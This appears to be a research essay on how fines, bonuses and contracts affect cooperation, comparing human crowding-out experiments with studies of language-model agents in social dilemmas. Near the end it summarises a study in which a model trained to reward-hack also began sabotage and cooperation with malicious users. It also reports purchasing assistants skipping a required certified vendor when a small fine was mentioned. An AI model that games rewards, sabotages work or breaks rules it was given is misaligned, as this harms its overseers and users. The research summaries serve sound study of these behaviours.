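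An agent with λ near zero should ignore an unenforced agreement in a prisoner's dilemma, because the agreement doesn't change any payoffs. Yet the average score rose from 9.2 to 88.7 when agents made such an agreement. They also put in high effort, even though the agreement couldn't mention effort.

One likely reason is the prompt. In the paper's example, the text of the agreement is followed by an instruction to honour the commitment and follow the agreed terms. An agent with no other goal may have just done as it was told. Selfish agents were also told to maximise their own payoff, and they scored only 10.4.

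The λ model considers only payoffs, so it may also miss something that matters to these agents, such as a dislike of breaking promises. An agent with that dislike looks the same as a selfish one until it has made a promise. Negotiation could also have led the models to treat the game as a joint project. Removing the instruction to honour the agreement would help separate these explanations. Until somebody tries this, the high scores show only that models will often keep an agreement when nothing in their prompt conflicts with it, not that they care about their partners. Agents with no instruction did slightly worse when code enforced the contract, and considerably worse in the stag hunt, which could be a sign of crowding out.

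### The fishing commons

The second experiment gave five agents a lake containing 100 tons of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the lake collapsed. The agents could sustain a catch of 10 tons each a month, or 600 tons over the 12 months. In another version, the growth rate fluctuated randomly. Huang and colleagues varied the number of prosocial agents from zero to five and again compared no contract, unenforced agreements and contracts in code.

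Averaged across all contract types, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones increased the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake's fish population alive about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons to the catch. Contracts written in code reduced it by 28 tons when growth was predictable.

The code contracts did badly because the agents set the catch limits too low. One GPT-4o group allowed each member only 1.5 tons a month until the fish stock recovered to 75 tons. Agents rarely corrected such mistakes, renegotiating in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was provably inefficient. Prosocial agents also made this kind of mistake. In five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents, code contracts and random growth, the fish stock always survived, but in three of the runs each agent caught only about one ton at a time.

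These results are good evidence that a shared goal helps agents manage a commons, but they provide little support for the theorem. With predictable growth, the ideal contract was one sentence long, but the agents failed to write it. With random growth, a contract could still set limits according to the stock of fish, which everybody could see, so the randomness didn't make contracts incomplete as it was supposed to. Nor did it make them less useful. Unenforced agreements helped by about the same amount, and the loss from contracts in code shrank from 28 tons to 5.

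### A prompt is not a disposition

In both experiments, prosociality was an instruction to maximise the group's total. According to the fishing prompt, each agent's reward would even include what the others caught, so an agent that cared only about its own score would still have reason to help the group. The results show that models can pursue a collective goal when someone gives them one, and that this works in situations a contract can't cover. They provide little evidence about whether a model would do the same when a user has instructed it to get the best deal. The experiments also compared only a λ of zero with an unlimited λ, so they don't test whether a λ of 2 or 3 would be enough.

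Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs a λ of only one third to cooperate with a known defector, so any agent prosocial enough to sustain mutual cooperation will also keep cooperating with a partner that always defects. The prosocial agent will get 0 while its partner gets 5. In the fishing game, a single defector can destroy the stock for everyone.

A contract can limit this damage even if the operator can't observe effort. In the units of the manual example, a careful cooperator gets −2 if its partner defects. If a contract makes both deliver, the worst a selfish partner can do is work carelessly, which leaves the careful agent with 13 instead of 16. The contract covers what the operator can check, and prosociality is needed only for the rest. But this calculation assumes that a contract with fines doesn't change λ.

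## How incentives can weaken people's willingness to cooperate

Parents who used private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, had to collect their children by four in the afternoon. When some came late, a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten centres over 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks they only observed. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late, and dropped it at the start of week 17. The other four never had a fine. The average number of late pick-ups per centre each week was:

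| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled where parents were fined, and they stayed high after the fine was removed. Even at the higher rate, only about one pick-up in nine was late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter would have cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

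One possible explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's extra time. While they thought of it as a kindness, they tried not to take advantage of it, but once they were paying for it, they may have felt free to buy as much as they liked. When the fine ended, the extra time became free, but parents did not go back to treating it as a kindness.

Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation that has nothing to do with ethics. The contract stated the closing time but not what would happen if parents missed it, so parents might have feared that a centre would expel a child who was often picked up late. From the fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. Completely selfish parents would then come late more often, and carry on after the fine ended because they had learned that the manager was lenient. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their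 data can't rule out either explanation.

The difference matters for writing rules. If parents stopped feeling guilty, the fine weakened a good motive. If they stopped fearing expulsion, the fine replaced a vague but possibly severe penalty with a mild one, and purely self-interested parents would have reacted the same way. A platform operator could make this second mistake by announcing a small fine for flooding the database when the agents' owners had previously feared a ban.

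The day-care result may also be less general than its fame suggests. In a later online survey describing the same situation, respondents said that a fine would make them late less often and that they would return to their original level of lateness once it ended. There was very little sign that the fine had weakened their social motives. A similar survey about declaring income for tax also found that fines deterred people. People may act differently in practice from how they answer a survey, but the original finding comes from only six centres in one city. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

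### The assumption that motives add up

Relying on prosociality for whatever a contract can't cover, as in the manual example, assumes that the contract's fines don't weaken that prosociality. Economists call this assumption separability. Bowles explains in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (2008) that under separability people can have ethical motives, but incentives leave those motives unchanged. If conscience gives somebody a reason worth 10 to help and a payment adds a reason worth 5, the two together are worth 15. A total below 15 is called crowding out, and a total above 15 is called crowding in.

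An incentive can crowd out good motives and still increase cooperation. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) illustrates this with a public goods experiment on 192 German students. With no bonus, a selfish student would have contributed 25 units, but the average was 37. When the experimenters offered a large bonus to the highest contributor in each group, the average rose to 53.

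The large bonus raised the average contribution from 37 to 53, but it would have led even selfish students to contribute 50. If the students' generosity had stayed the same, the average would have been 62, so about three quarters of their generosity had disappeared. A researcher who looked only at the rise in the average would have missed this. A smaller bonus barely changed the average, which was 38.

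Bowles and Polanía-Reyes separate two effects in these figures. Some of the generosity disappeared as soon as there was any bonus, which they call categorical crowding out. More disappeared as the bonus grew, which they call marginal crowding out. If the categorical effect is strong, a very small incentive can be worse than none.

### When crowding out calls for a larger incentive

*Social Preferences and Public Economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2007) works out what a planner should do if incentives affect people's values. In one example, a government wants people to complete a certain number of hours of first-aid training. Suppose a person needs a benefit of at least 20 to justify the time and effort of the last hour. She gets 5 from the training itself and another 10 from her sense of duty. This leaves her 5 short, so the government offers a subsidy, s, for each hour.

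The model uses δ (delta) for the effect of each unit of subsidy on her values. She completes the training if her private benefit, her values and the subsidy, plus δs, add up to at least the cost. The smallest subsidy that works is therefore

s = (marginal cost − private benefit − values) / (1 + δ).

The top of the fraction is the shortfall of 5. The result depends heavily on δ:

| δ | Subsidy needed | Values that remain |
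|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (crowding in) | 4 | 11 |
| 0 (separability) | 5 | 10 |
| −0.5 (crowding out) | 10 | 5 |
| −1 or lower | no subsidy works | |

Suppose δ is −0.5 and the government pays 5 because it assumed separability. Her values drop from 10 to 7.5, leaving the total 2.5 short of 20. A subsidy of 10 lowers her values to 5 but brings the total to 20. At δ = −1, each unit of subsidy lowers her values by one unit, so paying her has no net effect, and below −1 it makes her train less.

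A planner with a fixed target who discovers crowding out should offer a larger subsidy, unless δ is −1 or lower, in which case it should offer none. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the planner who raises the subsidy to a doctor who learns that a drug is weaker than expected and may prescribe a higher dose.

The formula applies only while the person still has values to lose, and Bowles and Hwang assume that her initial values are at least as large as the subsidy. If values can't fall below zero, a subsidy of 15 would be enough even if it destroyed all her values, because 5 plus 15 is 20. The government would pay three times as much as under separability, but the training would get done. This may explain why small payments can do harm when large ones don't. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students paid 0.10 shekels for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than students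 offered no payment per answer.

The best size for an incentive also depends on the planner's goal. In Bowles and Hwang's analysis, a planner that maximises people's total wellbeing, including the satisfaction they get from acting on their values, should respond to crowding out with smaller incentives. If the planner counts only material costs and benefits, crowding out can justify either larger or smaller incentives. Crowding out makes incentives less effective, so the planner gets less for its money, but it also leaves the public good in shorter supply, which can make each extra contribution more valuable.

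### Why incentives change motives

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments that allowed a test of separability, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. They classified cases of crowding out by four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the incentive affects | Share of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | What people believe about the rule-maker | 29% |
| Framing | What behaviour seems appropriate | 49% |
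| Loss of autonomy | Whether people feel they are acting freely | 25% |
| Learned preferences | What people come to want over time | 18% |

The shares overlap because many experiments fit more than one mechanism. Another 31% of the experiments appear under crowding in.

A trust game by Fehr and Rockenbach shows how an incentive can weaken cooperation by revealing something unwelcome about the person who imposes it. An investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenter tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. The investor could also threaten to fine the trustee for returning less than a stated amount. When investors asked for most of the gains, those who threatened the fine got back 22% of the money the trustee could have kept, while those who chose not to use it got back 60%. When investors asked for half of the gains or less, the threat made no significant difference.

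Trustees seem to have objected to greed more than to the fine. But Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that a greedy request also cost more to meet, so selfish trustees may simply have preferred to pay the fine. Either way, the third of investors who gave up the option of a fine earned 50% more than those who used it.

An incentive can change how people see a decision even when the person who benefits from it didn't choose it. Researchers in 15 societies asked people to divide a sum of money with a passive recipient, first alone and then in front of an onlooker who could pay to fine them for being stingy. Gifts rose significantly in only two societies and fell significantly in four, even though the risk of a fine gave people a reason to be more generous. In Accra, Ghana, gifts were 30% lower with the onlooker present. Across the study, followers of Islam or Christianity gave 23% more than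 people with no world religion when nobody could fine them. That difference almost vanished when somebody could, perhaps because the risk of a fine made the decision seem financial rather than moral.

A payment can also make it harder for other people to see that someone has a good motive. In a Swedish experiment with 262 students, offering money reduced the share of women willing to become blood donors from 52% to 30%, but it had no effect on men. The drop among women disappeared when participants could give the payment to charity. Donors who gave the money away could still show that they weren't donating blood to get paid.

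The effect of losing autonomy is harder to isolate. Falk and Kosfeld let employers either set a minimum level of output or leave the choice to the worker. Workers had to give up something to produce any output, so a selfish worker would have produced nothing without a minimum. Employers who expected selfish workers should therefore always have set one. Yet workers produced less when employers set a minimum. At the lowest minimum tested, employers who set it earned half as much as those who didn't. Most workers also saw the minimum as a sign of distrust, so resentment at being controlled may only partly explain why they produced less.

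Learned preferences are changes in what people value that last after an incentive is removed. In a public goods experiment, Swiss students who had played under an effective incentive scheme later contributed 26% less without it than students who had never experienced it. Hwang and Bowles suggest how this could spread through a society. If a city pays volunteers, onlookers can't tell who would have volunteered for nothing, and may think people are more selfish than they are. People who copy what seems common will then become more selfish themselves. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that no experiment has tested this mechanism, and that an experiment lasting a few hours is unlikely to reveal how people acquire lasting values.

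Their percentages don't show how often incentives backfire in ordinary life, because the experiments put people in situations where generosity matters, so there were usually generous motives to crowd out. Few of the experiments were designed to tell the mechanisms apart. Purely selfish people have no generous motives to lose, and several studies found that crowding out was strongest among those who had been most generous to begin with. A rule designed for selfish people may therefore do the most damage among those who least need it. Whether language models have motives that incentives could weaken in this way is a separate question.

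### When incentives strengthen good motives

Two experiments with rural Colombians who depended on forests or similar resources show how much the result can vary. In both, participants chose how much to take from a shared resource. In the one Bowles describes, they first played eight rounds with no special rules and took about halfway between the selfish amount and the amount that was best for the group. Some groups could then talk but couldn't make binding promises. Others faced inspections and a fine too small to make restraint profitable.

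Groups that talked showed more restraint than before. Groups that faced the fine began close to the best amount, but by the last three rounds their choices were almost completely selfish. They gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that talked did.

In the other experiment, which Cardenas published in 2004, participants without a fine took 44% less than selfish people would have. With a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish people facing the same fine, so their restraint increased by more than the money could explain. Raising the fine made almost no difference. Cardenas concluded that the fine worked mainly by reminding participants that one person's use of the resource affected everybody else.

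A public goods experiment in Italy supports the same conclusion. Telling participants that they were obliged to contribute a certain amount had a larger effect when combined with a weak financial incentive, but strengthening the incentive did not increase the effect further. Without the stated obligation, even the strong incentive had no effect. A designer who announces a fine should therefore also explain what it is for.

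Sanctions can also protect people who are willing to cooperate but don't want others to take advantage of them. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan contributed more to a common fund when the experimenters told them that other players would be punished for not contributing. The students weren't subject to the punishment, so it gave them no financial reason to contribute. In a group of conditional cooperators, penalties for a few free-riders may therefore do more good than we would predict from the deterrence inequality pS ≥ g.

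The effect of a penalty also depends on who imposes it and who receives it. When cooperative players fine free-riders, the free-riders often contribute more, and even spoken disapproval can have this effect. But players who are fined after contributing more than the others tend to contribute less afterwards. An experiment with student groups around the world found that this kind of punishment was more common in countries with weak civic norms and weak rule of law. In many countries, it left the group worse off than if punishment had been impossible.

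### Why medium enforcement can be the worst

Penalties can also drive out honesty without changing how anyone feels about the penalties. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2000) considers a customer deciding whether to sign a contract with a supplier. If the customer signs, the supplier either does the work or breaks the contract. Some suppliers would feel too guilty to break it, while others care only about money.

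Suppose both sides earn 1 if the supplier does the work and nothing if they don't sign. If the supplier breaks the contract and gets away with it, it earns 2 and the customer loses 0.5. If a court enforces the contract, the customer gets 1 after all, and the supplier is left with 0.5 after paying the legal costs. Suppose also that customers can recognise an honest supplier. The suppliers' average earnings then depend on how likely the court is to enforce the contract:

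| Chance of enforcement | Honest supplier | Money-minded supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 |

At 80%, breaking the contract is unprofitable, so both types of supplier do the work. At 20%, breaking it would be profitable, but customers know this and sign only with suppliers they trust. At 50%, the court protects customers well enough that they can expect a small profit of 0.25 even from a supplier that will break the contract, so they sign with everybody, and the money-minded supplier earns more than the honest one.

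Bohnet and colleagues assume that more profitable preferences spread. Under that assumption, honesty becomes more common when enforcement is weak and dies out when it is medium (with these payoffs, a chance of enforcement between one third and two thirds). When enforcement is strong, everybody keeps the contract, so honesty makes no difference.

A laboratory experiment with 154 American students supported the prediction. Groups first played under weak, medium or strong enforcement, then all played the final rounds under weak enforcement. By then, medium enforcement had made participants less trustworthy, while weak and strong enforcement had made them more trustworthy.

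The case for weak enforcement depends on customers being able to judge which suppliers to trust. Bohnet and colleagues say that customers need fairly good information, though their judgments don't have to be right every time. Customers may lack that information on a platform where a dishonest supplier can open a new account and buy favourable reviews. Cautious customers would then turn away honest suppliers along with dishonest ones, so honesty would no longer be an advantage.

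### Constitutions for knaves

Bruno Frey, who helped develop that model, applies the idea of crowding out to whole political systems in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (Frey, 2002). He argues that laws based on distrust can destroy the goodwill that citizens and politicians feel towards the state. If so, following Hume's maxim could help to produce the knaves it was meant to guard against. Frey would still keep penalties. He says that a constitution must be strict enough to deter people from exploiting it, while still conveying trust.

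Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, add that people's motivation weakens when they feel a rule controls them, but can grow stronger when they feel it supports them. Having a say in the rules should help. As evidence, they compare tax evasion across Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below average, after allowing for differences such as income and tax rates. In the cantons that relied most on elected representatives, it was 4 points above average. The frequency of audits and the size of fines had no statistically detectable effect.

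These figures fit Frey's theory but are not a strong test of it. They compare cantons by how much citizens could take part in politics, not by how much the law reflected distrust of them. Cantons with more civic-minded citizens may also have been more likely to adopt or keep direct democracy. And if the authorities audited more where they expected more evasion, audits could have deterred evasion without the figures showing it.

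Defenders of constitutions for knaves argue that Frey has cause and effect backwards. They say political life turns people into knaves under any constitution, and firm constraints cultivate virtue better than leaving politicians free does. Aristotle's account of habit suggests this could happen through practice. Officials who have to publish their accounts and explain their decisions regularly practice behaving well, and some may come to value it. The Hokkaido experiment suggests another way, since officials who want to be honest can do so without losing out if they know that dishonest colleagues will be punished.

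The experiments partly support both sides, because the same kind of penalty can weaken good motives in one setting and strengthen them in another. They support Bowles's objection to Farrant and Paganelli's tally of losses, and the harm to people's motives may persist after the rules change. This weakens the worst-case argument for strict rules but does not refute it, because a community that knaves can exploit freely may lose far more than one with strict rules.

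Frey's emphasis on participation has some experimental support too. In a public goods game with 102 Swiss students, mild sanctions had no significant effect on average contributions when the experimenter imposed them, but contributions were much higher when the players had voted for the same sanctions. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that only the vote showed free-riders that their peers disapproved of them. Groups that voted for sanctions may also have been more cooperative from the start, in which case an operator that only copied their rules would get less cooperation than it expected.

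## Whether incentives change the dispositions of language-model agents

A fine or bonus could weaken a language model's willingness to cooperate in two ways. If an agent's prompt describes the incentive, the wording may lead the agent to treat the situation as a business transaction. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, so the effect ends with the conversation unless the agent keeps a record of it. If a developer instead rewards a behaviour during training, the weights do change, and the model may act differently in later conversations where nobody mentions a reward.

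Some of Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's explanations of crowding out in people apply better to models than others. An agent could infer bad news from a fine, for instance that other agents are cheating. It could also associate prices with bargaining because people do so in the text it learned from. Neither response requires feelings. Resentment at losing autonomy, however, requires a wish to decide for oneself, and the Swedish women who stopped volunteering as blood donors when offered money seem to have cared how generous they looked. There is little reason to assume that a model has either concern, though it might imitate people who do. The explanation closest to what happens in training is that incentives affect which preferences people learn.

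### A small fine in the prompt

The most direct test resembles the day-care study. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose one of five vendors for printer toner. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. The prompt contained a request for good value and a note from the legal department about a state regulation on certified vendors.

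Some versions of the note also mentioned a fine. The small fine was $2,400, with an audit "unlikely but possible", and the large one was $7,200, with an audit "likely". The note presented the rule as a requirement, as a regulation the state had enacted, or as optional. Each model answered each version 25 times. The table shows how often the assistant chose a certified vendor, averaged across the twelve models:

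| Rule presented as | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Required** | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| **Enacted** | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| **Optional** | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

When the rule was a requirement, mentioning a small fine reduced compliance from 98% to 84%. Most of the drop came from three models. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%, and GLM 4.7 Flash from 83% to 62%. Five of the others complied every time, with or without the fine. The larger drop in the second row is harder to interpret, because only the version with no fine included a statement that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the regulation.

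Okamoto and colleagues conclude that stating a penalty turned a prohibition into a cost-benefit calculation, as the fine may have done for the parents in Haifa. But their result has the same ambiguity as the day-care study, because the small fine also shows that enforcement is weak. If the chance of an audit is 20%, the figure the researchers use for "unlikely but possible", the expected fine is $480, while the cheap toner saves $2,400. An assistant that had assumed ordinary enforcement would have good reason to switch, even if its attitude to the rule hadn't changed.

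Other results also suggest that beliefs about enforcement mattered. Compliance recovered as the fine and the chance of an audit rose. With the enacted rule and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when the employee mentioned that another office had just been fined. That message also said the legal department wanted staff to keep the case in mind, which may have contributed to the increase.

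Changing the word for the penalty gave only weak evidence that a fine works like a price. If it does, calling it a "charge" should reduce compliance. With the medium fine, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the note said "fine" and 28% when it said "charge". But it complied 60% of the time with "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial, and "fine" and "charge" gave almost identical results when the penalty was small or large. The 28% is one low figure among fifteen, each based on about 25 answers.

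It is also unclear whether the models had any prosocial motive to lose. With no regulation in the prompt, they chose certified vendors at most 8% of the time, so the fine can hardly have weakened a concern for the environment. It did make some models less willing to follow a rule, which still matters to platform operators because a code of conduct relies on that willingness.

Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of fines out of the prompt for models such as Gemini and Gemma. That would be difficult on an open platform, because owners need to know the penalties and can tell their agents about them. A fine that was large and likely enough also worked, at least for rules presented as requirements. Adding a social reason helped too. Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 68% when it was told that local groups were criticising companies without certified suppliers.

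### Willingness to help, and what happened with recycling

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, asked about prosocial behaviour more directly. They had five models play 104 simulated people, each with an age, an income, a personality and other traits. Each agent rated its willingness to volunteer, help, donate, cooperate, share information and recycle on a seven-point scale. The researchers then added one of four policies to the prompt: a regulation, an economic incentive, a moral appeal, or information about what others were doing.

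Regulation raised willingness most consistently. Economic incentives had mixed effects, and only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 became more willing in all six scenarios. In the recycling scenario, several models became slightly less willing under some policies. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the policies may have provoked resistance or reduced intrinsic motivation, an effect known as crowding out.

A simpler explanation is that willingness to recycle was already high, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. The agents were also asked to act as humans, so even a real decline might show only that models can reproduce a familiar human reaction. Their ratings also had no consequences for them. An agent that rates its willingness to share at six out of seven might still keep everything in a game with payoffs.

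Unfair incentives had a clearer effect. When some agents got less recognition than others for the same contribution, prosocial ratings from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 fell by 25% to 32%. Unequal burdens reduced them by 19% to 23%. If agents' stated willingness predicts their behavior, paying bonuses to only some of the agents doing the same work might do more harm than paying none.

### Punishment in a public goods game

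Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested agents' actual choices in a public goods game, which groups of four played for ten rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In some games, agents could then pay one token to take three from another member. In comparable experiments with people, this option raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens.

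It did not help the models, six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their final contributions were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. Teo also changed the name of the punishment in four of the models while keeping its effect the same. The table shows average contributions in the last round, with model size in billions of parameters:

| Model size | No punishment | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
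|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| **7** | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| **14** | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| **32** | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Teo attributes the fall in contributions to what the sanctions cost the agents, not to what they were called. If agents gave less because the penalty sounded like a price, calling it a "fee" should have produced consistently low contributions. That label produced the lowest contributions in the largest model but the highest in the 7-billion-parameter model.

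How agents used punishment supports this. In three of the six models, members who contributed more also received more punishment. Taking tokens from generous members gives them an incentive to be less generous, so a drop in contributions doesn't show that the incentive weakened anyone's motives. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead, and its contributions barely changed. But the choice of whom to punish can't fully explain the drops, because the 3-billion-parameter model punished high and low contributors about equally and had the largest drop.

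### Whether a promised reward does anything

An incentive may not give a language model a reason to act. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Promising money for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. Some tasks were too easy to leave room for improvement, but the sudokus were not, since the models solved only a quarter of them. However, the experiment limited each answer, including any reasoning, to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), which restricted how much harder a model could work.

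Perhaps the models had no use for money. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, addressed this possibility by first measuring what each model preferred. Seven models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, with a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

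Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised. They preferred the version written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models were capable of doing better. When the promised outcome was harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no promised outcome.

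Rewards may influence which task a model picks more than how well it performs. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), promising $1,000 for a task made five models report more motivation and choose that task more often, but the effects on performance were mixed. Describing a task as meaningless reliably reduced effort and quality. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) reports that off-the-shelf agents cooperate more in economic games than agents that care about payoffs would, and that they respond little to incentives.

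The purchasing assistants, by contrast, responded strongly to large fines, probably because the fines fell on a company whose money the prompt had asked them to save, whereas a personal bonus served no goal the model had been given. An operator should therefore tie incentives to what the agent's owner has asked it to achieve. A bonus promised to the agent itself may bring no benefit to offset any harm its wording does.

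### Enforced and unenforced agreements

In Huang and colleagues' games with hidden effort, the lower scores under enforced contracts could be a sign of crowding out. For agents with no instruction about what to maximise, the scores for each model, out of 100, were:

| Model | Stag hunt, enforced | Stag hunt, unenforced | Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
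| **GPT-4o** | 73.3 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 92.7 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 82.7 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 72.0 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 98.0 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 96.7 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 87.3 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 59.3 |
| **Average** | 82.4 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 88.7 |

Scores were lower with enforcement in nine of the ten comparisons. On average, enforcement appears harmful only in the stag hunt, because Grok's result in the prisoner's dilemma offsets most of the difference there. We would expect this pattern if enforcement made agents feel less responsible for the effort that the contract couldn't cover.

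However, the margins of error are wide. GPT-4o's stag hunt scores, for example, were 73.3 ± 29.9 with enforcement and 89.3 ± 21.5 without. The two ranges overlap in all ten comparisons. The comparisons also share models and scenarios, so nine results in the same direction are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

The agents may also have written different contract terms, because Huang and colleagues told them before negotiations whether anyone would enforce the agreement. The researchers also did not measure how accurately the code reproduced the terms of the enforced agreements. A badly written contract could lower the score without affecting the agents' motives.

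When prompted to maximise its own payoff, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 23.3 in the stag hunt with enforcement and 49.3 without. An agent following that instruction should have little generosity to lose, so something other than lost generosity probably caused at least part of the drop. A cleaner comparison would give every pair the same contract and change only whether code enforced it.

### Rewards during training

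In training, a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The reward is this score, not a promise that the model reads. The adjustment may also strengthen other tendencies along with the rewarded one, so it can have side effects even if the model has no self-image to protect.

Suppose a developer rewards agents for holding back queries when a shared database is busy, and every training prompt mentions a bonus for doing so. The model might learn to hold back in general. It might instead learn to hold back when a prompt offers a bonus, and do so less than it did before training when no bonus is offered. Only the second result would resemble crowding out, but both could produce the same final training score.

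The closest evidence comes from training that rewarded cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misconduct.

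The result from MacDiarmid and colleagues shows that the same reward can leave a model with different dispositions depending on how the prompt describes the rewarded act. They do not call this crowding out, and the experiment does not test for crowding out, because the training rewarded bad conduct instead of good conduct. Permitting the rewarded act also stopped one kind of misconduct from leading to others, which differs from the effect often attributed to the day-care fine.

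### The experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments adds an incentive, removes it and compares the agents' behaviour with their starting level. The three-player public goods game would suit such a test. A bonus of 0.2 from outside the group would reduce the cost of contributing a unit from 0.5 to 0.3. A selfish agent would still keep its unit, while an agent with a fixed λ above zero would have more reason to contribute. A fall in contributions would therefore mean that the bonus had changed something other than the payoffs.

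The experiment would have three stages:

1. All groups play without a bonus, which establishes the starting level.
2. Half the groups, chosen at random, receive the bonus while the others continue as before.
3. The bonus ends, and all groups play under the original rules again.

The experiment needs groups that never receive a bonus because contributions can change over time without one. In Teo's games, agents' contributions mostly stayed level or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's usually fall. The researchers should also tell the agents that a lottery decides which groups get the bonus, so that the agents don't treat it as evidence of how the other players behave.

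In the third stage, some agents should keep the record of earlier rounds and others should start a new conversation. If only those with the record contribute less, the cause is the text in their context window. To study training, the researchers would train one copy of a model with the bonus and another for just as long without it, then test both with no bonus in the prompt. If the first copy contributed less, that would be evidence that the incentive had changed the model's disposition.

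The agents' starting level of prosociality must leave room for change in both directions, because agents with a λ near zero could hardly become less prosocial and agents told to maximise the group's total could hardly become more so. The sample must also be much larger than 25 answers per condition, since researchers would need about 300 independent decisions in each group to detect a fall from 80% to 70% reliably.

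## Whether prosociality survives stronger reasoning and further training

Models may also become less cooperative as developers train them to reason better, even if no one offers them a bonus or threatens them with a fine. Some researchers suspect that the cooperation models inherit from their training text is a by-product of weak reasoning. A model that answers immediately might share because people in that text often do, while one that works through the payoffs first would calculate that it earns more by keeping everything. If these researchers are right, an operator that relies on inherited prosociality will lose some of it with each upgrade.

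Psychologists have proposed something similar about people. David Rand and colleagues found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute, although others dispute their interpretation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) looked for the same pattern in AI.

### Reasoning and cooperation in older models

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o in a one-off public goods game with four players, in which the pot doubled before the players split it. When the model answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it first worked through five or six sub-questions, it contributed less than half the time, and with fifteen it contributed in a third of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. But GPT-4o wrote the sub-questions itself, and in one trial the last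 of them was about ensuring its self-interest. Some of the drop may therefore come from the content of the sub-questions rather than their number.

The researchers then compared models from four developers with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of one-off games in which each model cooperated:

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
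|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / o1** | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
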